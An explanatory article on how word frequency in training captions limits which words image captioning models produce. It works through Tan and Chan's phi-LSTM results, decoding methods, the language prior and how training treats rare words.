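# How word frequency in training data limits what image captioning models can name

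## How a captioning model chooses its words

An image captioning model takes a picture as input and writes a sentence describing what it shows. One intended use is helping visually impaired people with the images on web pages. Since about 2014, most captioning models have been neural networks trained on photographs paired with captions that people wrote. They learn their words from those captions, and most of the distinct words in them are rare. In Flickr8k, a small dataset that much early work used, about two thirds of the distinct words occur fewer than five times.

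A captioning model tends to give a rare object the name of a more common one, and it also leaves out fairly frequent words when a more probable alternative exists. Word frequency, the number of times a word occurs in the training captions, is an obvious possible cause. But the image network may also miss the object, the training objective may give the right word too little weight, the procedure that assembles the sentence may discard it, or people may themselves prefer the plainer name. Telling these causes apart requires some understanding of how a model generates a caption.

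### One caption, word by word

Early captioning systems ran object detectors over a picture and inserted the results into sentence templates. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced this with a single network based on a design from machine translation. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into a sentence. The encoder is a convolutional neural network already trained to classify photographs. The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward.

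One of the captions their model produced was "A man throwing a frisbee in a park". To get there, the encoder first turns the pixels into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. The decoder takes in that vector, then a special start word, and computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose "a" comes out on top and the system picks it. The decoder now takes "a" as its next input, updates its memory and computes a fresh set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, in which "man" does well. This goes on until the system picks a special stop word. The probability of the full sentence $S$ for the image $I$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

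$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t} p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

To follow "a man throwing a" in a caption, the word "frisbee" must score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, given both the image and the preceding words. The model does not first identify the object and then look up its name. The preceding words alone make some continuations likely, such as "ball". Researchers call the probability of a word given only the words before it the language prior.

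How much the image influences each word depends partly on the model's architecture. The decoder in *Show and Tell* receives the image vector once, at the start, and then relies on its memory, where information about the image is mixed with the words so far. Feeding the vector in again at every step gave worse results because the network fit noise in the image. Other designs process the words in a separate network and combine its output with the image just before predicting the next word. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2017) compared these arrangements systematically in *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* and found that the choice made little difference to performance. Relying on a single vector was probably a bigger handicap. Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *From Show to Tell* that a single vector compresses the image so heavily that specific,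 fine-grained descriptions become hard to produce. Some failures to name a thing may therefore start before word frequency has any effect.

### Training on human captions

Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high probability to the captions people wrote. At each position the network receives the image and the human caption up to that point, and the training procedure checks how much probability it gave to the next human word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the caption:

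$$L(I,S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t(S_t)$$

The cross-entropy loss at each position depends only on the probability the network gave to the annotator's word. If that word is "frisbee" and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If the annotator wrote "disc" instead, the probability given to "frisbee" does not reduce the loss, even if "frisbee" was a sensible choice.

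Each occurrence of a word adds one term to the training objective, so a word that occurs five times in the training captions contributes five terms. This is how word frequency affects the model. Karpathy and Fei-Fei, who built a similar captioning model at about the same time, reported in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014) that the sentence-writing network was difficult to train, partly because of the difference in frequency between rare words and very common items such as "a" or the end marker.

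Two further details matter for later evidence. Vinyals and colleagues left the pretrained weights of the image network alone while training on captions, because changing them made results worse. A visual distinction that the original photo-sorting task never required may thus be missing from what the decoder receives, and more captions would not put it there. Then there is a mismatch between training and use. During training the network always continues a human sentence, but afterwards it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. (Many later models add a second stage of training, which rewards whole captions by reinforcement learning.)

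### From probabilities to a sentence

The trained network outputs probabilities for the next word, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to produce a sentence. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the best few at each step, up to a fixed number called the beam size. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability.

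Greedy choice and beam search can give different results. Suppose that after "a man" the model gives "throwing" a probability of 0.40 and "holding" 0.35, and that the best next word has a probability of 0.5 after "throwing" and 0.9 after "holding". Greedy choice picks "throwing", and its two-word continuation has a probability of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. Beam search with a beam size of two keeps both words and ranks the "holding" continuation higher, at 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. A word with a probability of 0.2 at every point where it would fit never appears under greedy choice if another word is always more probable. Sampling would choose it about one time in five at those points, but would also choose many wrong words.

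Most early captioning work used beam search because it scored better. Vinyals and colleagues used a beam size of 20, and switching to greedy choice lowered their results by an average of two points on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many word sequences a caption shares with human ones. But beam search also repeated many captions from the training data. At a beam size of 7, Karpathy and Fei-Fei found 60% of their model's captions word for word in the training data. With greedy choice the share fell to 25%, while CIDEr, another score for agreement with human captions, fell from 0.66 to 0.61. In *Show and Tell*, 80% of the top-ranked captions were already in the training set. Searching more thoroughly for the most probable sentence seems to produce more stock sentences, which do well on the usual scores but are unlikely to contain rare words.

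### The datasets and their long tail

Most of this early research relied on three datasets of photographs from the website Flickr, each photograph with five captions by crowd workers. The table gives the dataset sizes that Karpathy and Fei-Fei report and the approximate number of distinct words from the survey by Stefanini and colleagues. The last column shows how many words remained after Karpathy and Fei-Fei dropped those that occurred fewer than five times in the training captions.

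| Dataset | Images | Distinct words (approx.) | Words left after a cut-off of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,538 |
| Flickr30k | 31,000 | 18,000 | 7,414 |
| MS COCO | 123,000 | 27,000 | 8,791 |

MS COCO (Common Objects in Context) became the standard captioning dataset. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 413,915 captions for its 82,783 training images alone (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). The images came from Flickr searches that combined 80 object categories with various types of scene, so anything outside those categories appears more or less by accident. The instructions to workers also shaped the vocabulary. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, give people no proper names and write at least eight words.

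Chen and colleagues also worked out a simple model of when people use a word, which helps explain why some words are rare. Let $q$ be the probability that a thing appears in an image, $p$ the probability that a person uses a given word for it when it does, and $k$ the number of captions per image. The expected number of captions per image containing the word is then $kpq$. A word can be rare because the thing is rare (small $q$) or because people usually say something else, or nothing (small $p$). With five captions per image, an object that appears in ten images and that everyone names yields 50 mentions, as does an object that appears in 100 images and that one person in ten names. A plain word count can't distinguish these two cases. "Elephant" has a high $p$ because people who see an elephant nearly always write the word, though elephants are uncommon in the photographs, while the adjective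 "bright" has a low $p$.

Word counts in caption datasets are extremely skewed. A few frequent words (the head) account for most of the text, and a long tail of words each occur only a handful of times. *phi-LSTM* (Tan and Chan, 2016) gives the counts for Flickr8k, whose 30,000 training captions contain 324,481 words of running text but only 7,371 distinct words. A cut-off of five occurrences deletes 4,833 of the distinct words but only 2.48% of the running text, which is fewer than two occurrences per deleted word.

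This frequency cut-off makes engineering sense because each word in the vocabulary needs its own set of weights in the network's last layer, and one or two examples are very little data for fitting them. Some researchers drop the rare words from the captions, while others, including Tanti and colleagues, replace them with a single "unknown" token.

### A hard limit and a soft one

The model cannot output a word that the cut-off has removed from its vocabulary, however clearly the picture shows the thing. Tan and Chan found that the human captions for the 1,000 Flickr8k test images contain 3,147 distinct words, of which 1,228 are out-of-vocabulary. These words make up only about 3% of the running text in the test captions, so leaving them out barely affects scores based on word overlap.

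A second, soft limit applies to the words that survive the cut-off. In principle the model could choose any of them at every step, but some never get enough probability to be chosen. The soft limit turned out to be much tighter than the cut-off. Tan and Chan's trained vocabulary had 2,538 words, but over the 1,000 test images their own model used 154 of them, and their re-implementation of *Show and Tell* used 128. The statue that their model described as a person is an example of the soft limit, since "statue" occurs often enough in the training captions to escape the cut-off.

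Later models have mostly removed the hard limit on vocabulary by splitting rare words into smaller pieces. The technique came from machine translation, where Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) described it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as single symbols and rare ones remain in pieces. In their toy example, the algorithm learns from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and can then write the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er".

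"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" scored individual words in English to German translation on a scale to 100, combining the share of output words that were correct with the share of correct words that the system produced. On words absent from the training data, a system with a whole-word vocabulary and no dictionary to fall back on scored 0.0, while the best subword system scored 33.6. The same subword system scored 41.8 on rare words and 58.5 on all words, so it could produce some unseen words but still did worse on less frequent ones. Rare words are also easier to produce in translation than in captioning, because a translation system can often copy or adapt the spelling of the source word, while a photograph provides no spelling.

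When no piece fits, present-day large language models usually fall back on the raw bytes that encode the characters, a practice that Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025), in *Bit-level BPE*, describe as common. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, inherit their vocabularies from the language models inside them. Gemma 4's vocabulary, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), has 262,000 entries with byte-level encoding, so the model can spell any word. The image input has also grown, from one vector per picture in *Show and Tell* to as many as 1,120 visual tokens in Gemma 4 at its highest setting.

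The basic procedure is still the one from 2014. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model, which generates the answer token by token. The probability of the answer is still the same product, but over pieces of words instead of whole words. The model may now generate "frisbee" in two or three pieces, but the first piece still needs a higher probability than the first piece of "ball".

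A captioning model can't necessarily name an object in an image just because its language model has learned the word. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) removed from the image-text training data of the vision-language model LLaVA every pair that mentioned or probably showed certain things, including zebras and umbrellas. When questioned on its own, the language model still recognised the concepts from descriptions, as in "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?", but the training data no longer supplied pictures to go with the words.

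## The statue captioned as a person

Tan and Chan built phi-LSTM in 2016 to test whether a captioning model writes better sentences when it treats noun phrases as units, with word frequency as a side question. They trained the model on Flickr8k and Flickr30k, and one of the captions they printed describes a statue as a person. The caption gives the correct number of "persons" if the statue is counted as one. Tan and Chan attributed the mistake to insufficient training data for the word "statue", which occurs only 48 times in the Flickr8k training captions, about 0.015% of the running text.

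This is a sensible guess, but they did not test it, and it fits rather badly with the other counts they published in 2016 and in a 2017 sequel.

### Noun phrases first, then the sentence

A noun phrase is a noun and the words that belong to it, such as "a man" or "the gray shirt". Noun phrases make up more than half of the text in captions, and verbs and prepositions join them. Tan and Chan use two LSTMs to write captions, one for the phrases and one for the sentence.

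A grammar parser first extracts the noun phrases from the training captions, such as "the man", "the gray shirt" and "the large tricycle" from "The man in the gray shirt and sandals is pulling the large tricycle". The lower LSTM learns to generate these phrases from the image one word at a time, as *Show and Tell* does for whole captions. Its state after the last word serves as the vector for the whole phrase. The upper LSTM learns to generate the sentence. It also receives the image, then one phrase vector or linking word, such as "in", per step.

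To caption a new picture, the lower LSTM generates phrases by beam search. The model keeps the best few, six for Flickr8k, and discards any that are too improbable. The upper LSTM then builds the sentence, and whenever it predicts that a phrase comes next, it tries the remaining phrases.

On its own, the procedure would produce sentences made up almost entirely of different phrases for the main subject, because the model assigns them much higher probability than phrases for objects or scenery. Tan and Chan therefore added a second training objective, in which the upper LSTM learns to distinguish the correct phrase from randomly chosen wrong ones at each point where a phrase should come next.

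### What the two models wrote

Tan and Chan trained their re-implementation of *Show and Tell*, the word-by-word baseline, with the same strategy and tuning as phi-LSTM. On Flickr8k, phi-LSTM scored 63.6 and the baseline 60.2 on BLEU-1, which measures single-word matches. On BLEU-4, which extends to four-word sequences, they scored 16.6 and 16.5, which is no real difference.

Tan and Chan compared the baseline's 128 distinct words and phi-LSTM's 154 with those in the first human caption for each of the 1,000 test images. The human captions contain 1,187 distinct words from the models' vocabulary, so the baseline used about 11% as many words as people did and phi-LSTM 13%. People also wrote longer captions, averaging 11.1 words against 8.3 for the baseline and 6.8 for phi-LSTM. The extra length accounts for some of the gap but surely not most of it, since phi-LSTM used more distinct words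 than the baseline in less text.

Tan and Chan then listed the rarest words that each model used and the most frequent words that it never used. They considered only words that occur in the human captions for the test images, so every word on the lists had some connection to the pictures. The numbers in brackets are how often each word occurs in the training captions.

| Model (2016, Flickr8k) | Rarest words it used | Most frequent words it never used |
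|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word baseline | obstacle (93), surfer (127), bird (148), woods (155), snowboarder (166) | to (2,306), his (1,711), while (1,443), three (1,052), small (940) |
| phi-LSTM | overlooking (81), obstacle (93), climber (96), course (106), surfer (127) | while (1,443), green (931), by (904), one (876), another (713) |

The left-hand lists seem to support the frequency explanation, since neither model used any word on Tan and Chan's list with a count near 48. The right-hand lists fit it less well. phi-LSTM used "overlooking", which appeared 81 times in the training data, but never used "another", which appeared 713 times. The only word in both lists of omissions is "while", which appeared 1,443 times.

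Tan and Chan give two reasons for such omissions. Some of the words describe things that are hard to observe in a picture, and others have a more probable alternative, such as "the" for "another". This would explain why "another" appeared in no captions despite its 713 training examples.

### The 2017 sequel

Tan and Chan (2017), in *Phrase-based Image Captioning with Hierarchical LSTM Model*, revised the model and added MS COCO to the two Flickr datasets used in 2016. The upper LSTM generates a shortened sentence, such as "Man in shirt and sandals is pulling tricycle", and the model replaces each noun with a full phrase ending in that noun. Tan and Chan also adjusted the beam search scoring so that it no longer favoured short captions, and the average phi-LSTM caption on Flickr8k grew from 6.8 words to 9.7. A journal article on the same approach, *Phrase-based image caption generator with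 hierarchical LSTM network*, followed in 2019.

The new model keeps at least one candidate phrase for every different final noun, a small change that could matter a good deal for rare nouns. In the 2016 version, several phrases about "a man" could fill all six places on the list.

The next table gives the number of distinct words in the captions for the test images. The column for captions written by people counts only words in the models' vocabulary. The baseline used a beam size of three.

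| Dataset | Model vocabulary | People (five captions per image) | Baseline | phi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 2,538 | 1,919 | 196 | 212 |
| Flickr30k | 7,413 | 3,561 | 348 | 375 |
| MS COCO | 9,996 | 5,949 | 517 | 548 |

Tan and Chan conclude that both models use around 10% of the words open to them. This understates the models' share, because the human figure comes from five captions per image and each model wrote only one. phi-LSTM used 212 words on Flickr8k, which is 18% of the 1,187 words in a single set of human captions. Most of the vocabulary still goes unused by either measure, and a larger dataset did not help. MS COCO has about fifteen times as many images as Flickr8k, but the models used a slightly smaller share of the human words there. Widening the baseline's beam from three to twenty cut its MS COCO vocabulary from 517 words to 457 and raised the share of its captions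 that already existed in the training data from 64% to 77%.

The sequel also has new lists of rare and missing words. This time Tan and Chan listed the rarest words each model used, whether or not those words appeared in the human captions, and checked by hand which ones described the picture correctly.

| Dataset and model (2017) | Rarest words it used | Most frequent words it never used |
|---|---|---|
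| Flickr8k, baseline | stage (39), log (42), snowboarding (44), hind (44), kayak (54) | an (1,807), while (1,443), child (1,120), three (1,052), green (931) |
| Flickr8k, phi-LSTM | bubble (34), kayak (54), driving (55), tent (57), book (61) | while (1,443), child (1,120), three (1,052), one (876), her (861) |
| Flickr30k, baseline | tablecloth (40), tackled (48), dune (82), formations (82), fruits (88) | an (14,590), one (5,890), as (4,598), outside (4,273), their (3,702) |
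| Flickr30k, phi-LSTM | tackled (48), cows (49), chalkboard (52), tackle (86), handstand (91) | up (4,762), as (4,598), outside (4,273), from (3,721), their (3,702) |
| MS COCO, baseline | headboard (117), drivers (183), racquets (184), backs (219), herself (237) | by (16,378), there (12,109), three (10,612), several (9,082), sits (8,847) |
| MS COCO, phi-LSTM | clearly (70), unripe (94), printer (123), hangar (134), towering (176) | by (16,378), several (9,082), sits (8,847), area (8,377), one (8,335) |

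### Why frequent words go missing

Most of the omitted words in the right-hand column have an obvious alternative, and Tan and Chan go through them more or less word by word. The captions use "sitting" instead of "sits", "group of" instead of "several", and "boy" or "girl" instead of "child". They use more definite descriptions of the scene instead of general words for a place, such as "outside" and "area", and "next to", "in front of" or "near" instead of "by". None of these substitutions makes a caption wrong. For a model that always writes "sitting", using "sits" as well would add only variety.

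Other omissions do lose information. "Three" is much less likely to get a high probability than "a" or "two", so a model may describe three people as two. "Her" and "their" usually come before body parts, which are less conspicuous than the person, or before pets, where "a" is more probable. "While" and "as" mostly join two actions, and "one" often picks out a member of a group, as in a caption about two dogs, one black and one brown. Neither model wrote sentences like these, and Tan and Chan suspect that a model would have to attend to different parts of the image in turn to write them.

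"Green" poses a different problem. Flickr8k is full of green things that nobody calls green, such as grass and leaves, so the colour in a picture is a poor guide to whether the word belongs in the caption. In some cases, phi-LSTM wrote "a green shirt" for pictures of people covered by leaves, including a girl in a flowered dress.

The baseline never used "an" on Flickr30k, although the word occurs 14,590 times in the training captions. Tan and Chan argue that a word-by-word model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun or adjective. "A" is nearly always more probable, and after it, words like "orange" or "outdoor" become very unlikely. phi-LSTM, which compares whole phrases with each other, did produce "an orange shirt" and "an outdoor market". If they are right, a model can leave out an ordinary adjective because of the article before it, regardless of how often the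 adjective itself appears in the training captions.

A word can also be harmlessly absent because the model chose a different wording. For a picture of a snowboarder in mid-air, the baseline wrote that a man was "snowboarding", while phi-LSTM called the man a "snowboarder", which made the verb unnecessary.

### Horse figurines captioned as cows and sheep

The sequel contains a second case of a model mistaking a figure for a living thing. A human caption for one MS COCO photograph reads "Horse figurines next to walk on a table". For the same photograph, phi-LSTM generated "A group of three brown cows standing next to each other", and the baseline generated "A herd of sheep standing on top of a dirt field".

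Tan and Chan present the picture as a success because phi-LSTM wrote "three". They do not discuss the cows. Even the "three" may be a lucky guess. SPICE scores a caption by comparing its objects, attributes and relations with those in human captions. For counting on MS COCO, phi-LSTM scored 0.002 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.005. As Tan and Chan point out, the image network was trained to recognise objects, not to count them. For the same reason, the correct number of "persons" in the statue picture may be partly luck.

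Word frequency explains less of the figurine mistake than of the statue mistake. "Figurine" is presumably rare in the captions, which may be why neither model used it. But "horse" is not rare, because horses, cows and sheep are all among the 80 object categories used to search for MS COCO images. If frequency were the only problem, the models should have described real horses. They probably had trouble with the image itself, since small brown animals on a table lack the riders, fences and fields found in ordinary photographs of horses. The baseline's "dirt field" seems to follow from its mistake about the animals. After "a herd of sheep standing on top of a", "field" was far more likely than "table", whatever the picture showed.

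### Does the count of 48 explain the statue?

"Statue" was frequent enough to pass the cut-off, but the model still captioned the statue as a person. The case shows that a model can choose a more common name even when the correct word is in its vocabulary and has a few dozen training examples.

One example can't establish how often this happens. Tan and Chan picked the picture because they found it interesting, and they do not report how many statues the test images contain or how many the model named correctly. It is also unclear whether the shortage of training examples caused the mistake. To show that it did, they would have had to change the number of examples, retrain the model and see whether the caption changed. They only looked up the count after the mistake, and such a search will find a low count for any uncommon word that a model misses.

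The mistake with the statue could have other causes. Tan and Chan used the pretrained image network VGG-16 and, according to the sequel, kept its weights fixed, so its output may never have distinguished a stone man from a real one. Or the lower LSTM may have considered "a statue" but ranked it just too low to join "a man" and "a person" on the list of six phrases. In that case the decoding is partly at fault, and the 2017 rule of keeping a phrase for each noun might have kept "a statue" on the list.

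"Insufficient training data" may mean that the model had too little practice with the word, or that it saw too few statues to learn what they look like. With five captions per image, the word's 48 mentions could come from as few as ten of the 6,000 training photographs. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier write in *Flickr8k Dataset* that the photographs come from six Flickr groups and tend not to show well-known people or places. Many statues stand at well-known places, so this selection probably kept both statues and the word for them scarce.

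In a conference talk, *Image Captioning Using Phrase-Based Hierarchical LSTM Model*, Chan (2017) put the number of times a word must appear in the training data before a model can use it at 81 for phi-LSTM and 93 for the baseline. Both figures came from the 2016 lists of rarest words. If these were real minimums, neither model could have used "statue", which appears only 48 times, and that would fully explain why the statue was captioned as a person.

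But 81 and 93 are only the counts of the rarest listed words that two models happened to use on 1,000 images. The sequel's lists for Flickr8k include much rarer words, such as "bubble" (34 occurrences), "stage" (39), "log" (42) and "kayak" (54). A rare word in a caption may be wrong, so its use alone proves little. "Snowboarding" is a cleaner example because the baseline used it correctly. Tan and Chan give its frequency as 48 in the text and 44 in the table. "Statue" occurs 48 times in the Flickr8k captions, so "snowboarding" is at least as rare, whichever figure is correct.

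A word's share of the text doesn't work as a threshold either. "Tackled" also occurs 48 times, in the much larger Flickr30k, and phi-LSTM used it correctly for a football player. On MS COCO, the model wrote "unripe bananas" after seeing "unripe" 94 times in probably close to six million words of training captions. That is roughly 0.0016% of the text, about a tenth of the share "statue" had in Flickr8k.

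The 2016 and 2017 baselines were both re-implementations of *Show and Tell*, and Flickr8k's word counts are the same in both papers ("while" 1,443, "three" 1,052, "green" 931). But the baseline used 128 distinct words in 2016 and about 200 in 2017. Its rarest listed word went from "obstacle", with a count of 93, to "stage", with a count of 39, though part of that drop may come from the change in which words Tan and Chan counted.

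The frequent words that the baseline left out also changed. In 2016 it never wrote "to" or "his", but in 2017 it wrote both. In 2017 it never wrote "an" or "child", but it must have written them in 2016, because both are frequent enough that they would otherwise have been listed as omitted. This casts some doubt on the explanation for "an", since the 2016 baseline also chose its articles word by word. Something other than word frequency made the difference, perhaps the training settings or the decoding. The baseline's average caption also grew from 8.3 words to about 11, which leaves more room for unusual words.

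So a count of 48 made the model likely to omit "statue" but did not guarantee it. The difference from "snowboarding" may be that few other verbs fit a picture of someone on a snowboard, while a statue of a person looks like a person, and the words for people are among the most frequent in the dataset. Tan and Chan use this reasoning for frequent words, to explain why the model uses "sitting" rather than "sits", and it fits the statue at least as well as the low count does. The choice between such words can be close. In an undated captioning demonstration from the University of Toronto, two of the five captions generated for one picture contain "statue", one has "monument" instead, and two have neither. The university does not identify the model or its training captions, so the example can't show why the captions differ.

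Tan and Chan did not report the probability that phi-LSTM gave to "statue" when it wrote a word for a person, which would have helped to tell these possibilities apart. If "statue" had ranked a close second, that would suggest competition or decoding, while a much lower rank would suggest that the model had not learned to connect the picture with the word.

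## Why the more probable word wins

Tan and Chan used competition between words to explain why frequent words such as "another" go missing. The same reasoning covers the statue once the picture enters the calculation. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a word $w$ comes next, given the image $I$ and the caption so far $c$, is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$P(w \mid I, c) \propto P(I \mid w, c) \times P(w \mid c)$$

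The second factor is the language prior. The first is the visual evidence, which measures how probable this picture is among all the pictures for which people continue the caption with that word. When two words compete, only the ratios matter:

$$\frac{P(\text{statue} \mid I, c)}{P(\text{man} \mid I, c)} = \frac{P(I \mid \text{statue}, c)}{P(I \mid \text{man}, c)} \times \frac{P(\text{statue} \mid c)}{P(\text{man} \mid c)}$$

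A captioning model outputs one probability per word instead of computing the two factors separately. Cross-entropy training moves that probability towards the left-hand side of the first equation, which includes the prior. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) starts from the same decomposition for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The same reasoning applies to captioning, because choosing the next word is also classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. The main complication is that the prior changes with every word in a caption.

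### One chance in six

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a caption so far reads "a", and the picture shows a grey human figure standing still. Such a picture is 20 times as probable when the next word is "statue" as when it is "man". But after "a", people write "man" 100 times as often as "statue". The odds of "statue" against "man" are therefore 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. If these are the only two possible words, "statue" has a probability of one in six.

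On 1,000 pictures like this one, greedy decoding writes "man" every time, although the evidence for "statue" is strong in each picture. Sampling writes "statue" about 167 times. If the model's probabilities are right, people also wrote "statue" for about 167 of these pictures. Greedy decoding then gets the best score, agreeing with people about 833 times without ever writing "statue". Sampling agrees only about 722 times, because it often picks "statue" for the wrong pictures.

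Greedy decoding also creates a threshold, because it always picks the most probable word. With evidence of 90 to 1, "statue" has a probability of 47% and never appears, while at 110 to 1 it has a probability of 52% and always appears. A word's absence from the captions is therefore weak evidence of how much the model has learned about it.

At the other extreme, if a picture gives no evidence for one word over another, the evidence ratio is 1 and the choice depends only on the prior. This seems to have happened in a small captioning project by Bhatnagar, Mrunaal and Kamnure (2023), *Enhancing Image Captioning with Neural Models*. They trained on about 100,000 Yelp photographs with user-written captions. Their final model wrote "chicken and waffles" for 3,866 of 20,162 test pictures (19.2%), many of which looked nothing like the dish.

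### Frequent words that lose every time

Greedy decoding can also leave out a common word. Suppose that people describing a certain kind of picture write "sitting" 60% of the time and "sits" 40% of the time (again, invented numbers). Both words describe the same thing, so the picture gives no evidence for one over the other, and the evidence ratio is 1. Greedy decoding then picks "sitting" every time, and "sits" may never appear even if it has thousands of training examples.

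Better vision would not make the model choose "sits", because nothing in the picture distinguishes it from the more common word. More captions from the same people would not help either, since ten times as many captions would contain ten times as many uses of "sits" and its share would still be 40%. The model would still choose the word with the larger share.

An object with several names can also be at a disadvantage against an object with one, because the model divides its probability among the synonyms. Suppose that for a picture of a bronze figure the model gives "statue" 25%, "sculpture" 25%, "monument" 15% and "man" 35%. The three words for a made object total 65%, but greedy decoding writes "man".

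Sampling does not have this problem, and its randomness can be adjusted with a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the more probable words. At 0.5, the odds of 1 to 5 for "statue" become 1 to 25, so the word appears for 38 of 1,000 pictures instead of 167. At one third, the odds become 1 to 125, and "statue" appears about 8 times.

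The effect is large in practice. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, trained one captioning model on MS COCO and sampled five captions per test image at different temperatures. At 0.33 the captions contained 1,219 distinct words, and at 1 they contained 4,875. The weights were identical, so the model had some probability for thousands of words that it almost never wrote at the lower setting. Many of the extra words were presumably wrong, because the SPICE score fell from 0.187 to 0.144. (Reinforcement learning on caption scores also reduces diversity.)

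### How early words close off later ones

An early word choice can also rule out a later word, as Tan and Chan suspected of "a" and "an". Suppose a picture shows a man in an orange shirt and the caption so far is "a man wearing". The model gives "a" a probability of 0.8 and "an" 0.1, because most words for things people wear start with a consonant. After "an", the word "orange" has a probability of 0.9. After "a", "orange" has almost no probability, while "shirt" has 0.3 and "hat" 0.2.

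Greedy decoding picks "a" and loses "orange" for good. Beam search with a beam size of two keeps both articles for one step. It then compares the two-word continuations:

- "a shirt": 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- "a hat": 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- "an orange": 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The search keeps only the first two. A beam of three would keep "an orange" a little longer, but its caption would still need to become more probable than the one with "a shirt" by the end of the sentence, and it starts out much less probable. Even searching every possible caption would not help, because the most probable one contains "a shirt".

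Beam search finds probable sentences more reliably than greedy choice, so it may exclude words like "orange" more thoroughly. This would fit Tan and Chan's finding that their baseline used fewer distinct words with a wider beam. Luo and Shakhnarovich also found beam search accurate but repetitive. At the best settings for each method, five beam-search captions per image averaged 1.073 on CIDEr, against 0.941 for sampling. On Self-CIDEr, which measures how much the captions for one image differ from each other, beam search scored 0.588 and sampling 0.717.

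The chicken and waffles example shows how a model can string likely words together with little help from the picture. Bhatnagar and colleagues counted which words open the Yelp captions and which follow them. "The" is the most common first word and "chicken" is the second most common, so a beam of two or more keeps "chicken". The word that most often follows "chicken" is "and", and "waffles" is the second most common word after that. They conclude that the model falls back on common phrases when it can't tell what the picture shows.

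The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the word counts and did not check what the model writes without a picture. Their beam search also added up the word probabilities, giving later words less weight, whereas ordinary beam search multiplies them. Their method favours captions that start with highly probable words and stop early. The captions averaged about three words and together used 501 of the 30,012 words in the vocabulary.

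### What training does to a rare word's weights

The argument up to this point takes the model's probabilities as correct. Whether they are correct for rare words depends on the last layer of the network, which has one set of weights per word. A word's score is the product of its weights with the decoder's current output vector, which mixes the image with the words so far. After each word of a training caption, the cross-entropy loss moves the score of every word $w$ in the vocabulary in proportion to

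$$y_w - p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability the model gave the word, and $y_w$ is 1 if the annotator wrote it and 0 otherwise. If the annotator wrote "statue" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the score of "statue" rises by 0.99 units. If the annotator wrote "man" and the model gave "statue" 0.001, that score falls by 0.001 units. One pass through the Flickr8k captions raises the score of "statue" 48 times and lowers it more than 300,000 times.

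The downward steps for "statue" shrink as the word's probability shrinks. They balance the upward steps when its average probability, over all positions in the captions, equals its share of the text. The average is lower than that share if training stops before reaching the balance, or if the optimiser (the procedure that turns these steps into weight changes) shifts the balance point.

With plain gradient descent, training can end before a model has learned rare words. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified calculation in which the error on a class of frequency $\pi$ after $t$ updates is $(1-\alpha\pi)^t$ times the original error, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step size of 1, 100 updates remove nearly all the error on a class that makes up 10% of the data, but leave 90%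 of the error on a class that makes up 0.1%. In the paper's experiment with a small GPT-2 language model, gradient descent hardly reduced the loss on infrequent words, while Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by their recent size, made progress on words of all frequencies.

*The Equalization Losses* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the imbalance in image classifiers and object detectors by dividing the total of the upward steps in each class's score during training by the total of the downward steps. The ratio was close to 1 for frequent classes and close to 0 for rare ones, which suggests that training never reached the balance for the rare classes. Giving upward steps more weight and downward steps less for classes with a low ratio raised average precision by 6.4 points over the standard detector on LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 categories.

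The downward steps also differ in how much harm they do. Training moves a rare word's weights towards the output vectors for positions where that word is correct, and away from the vectors for positions where another word is correct. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, split the steps away into those from positions where the correct word was frequent and those from positions where it was another rare word. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, switching off one group of steps at a time, and found that the steps away from frequent words' positions did the harm.

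Their remedy weakens those steps in proportion to how rare the word is. Perplexity on rare words, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. The model's own text went from 91 distinct rare words to 345, slightly more than the 300 in the human text. This is good evidence that the skewed counts themselves suppress rare words, because the training text did not change. But the model had no images. In a captioning model the problem might be worse for "statue" than for "snowboarding", since the output vector for a picture of a statue probably resembles the one for a picture of a man.

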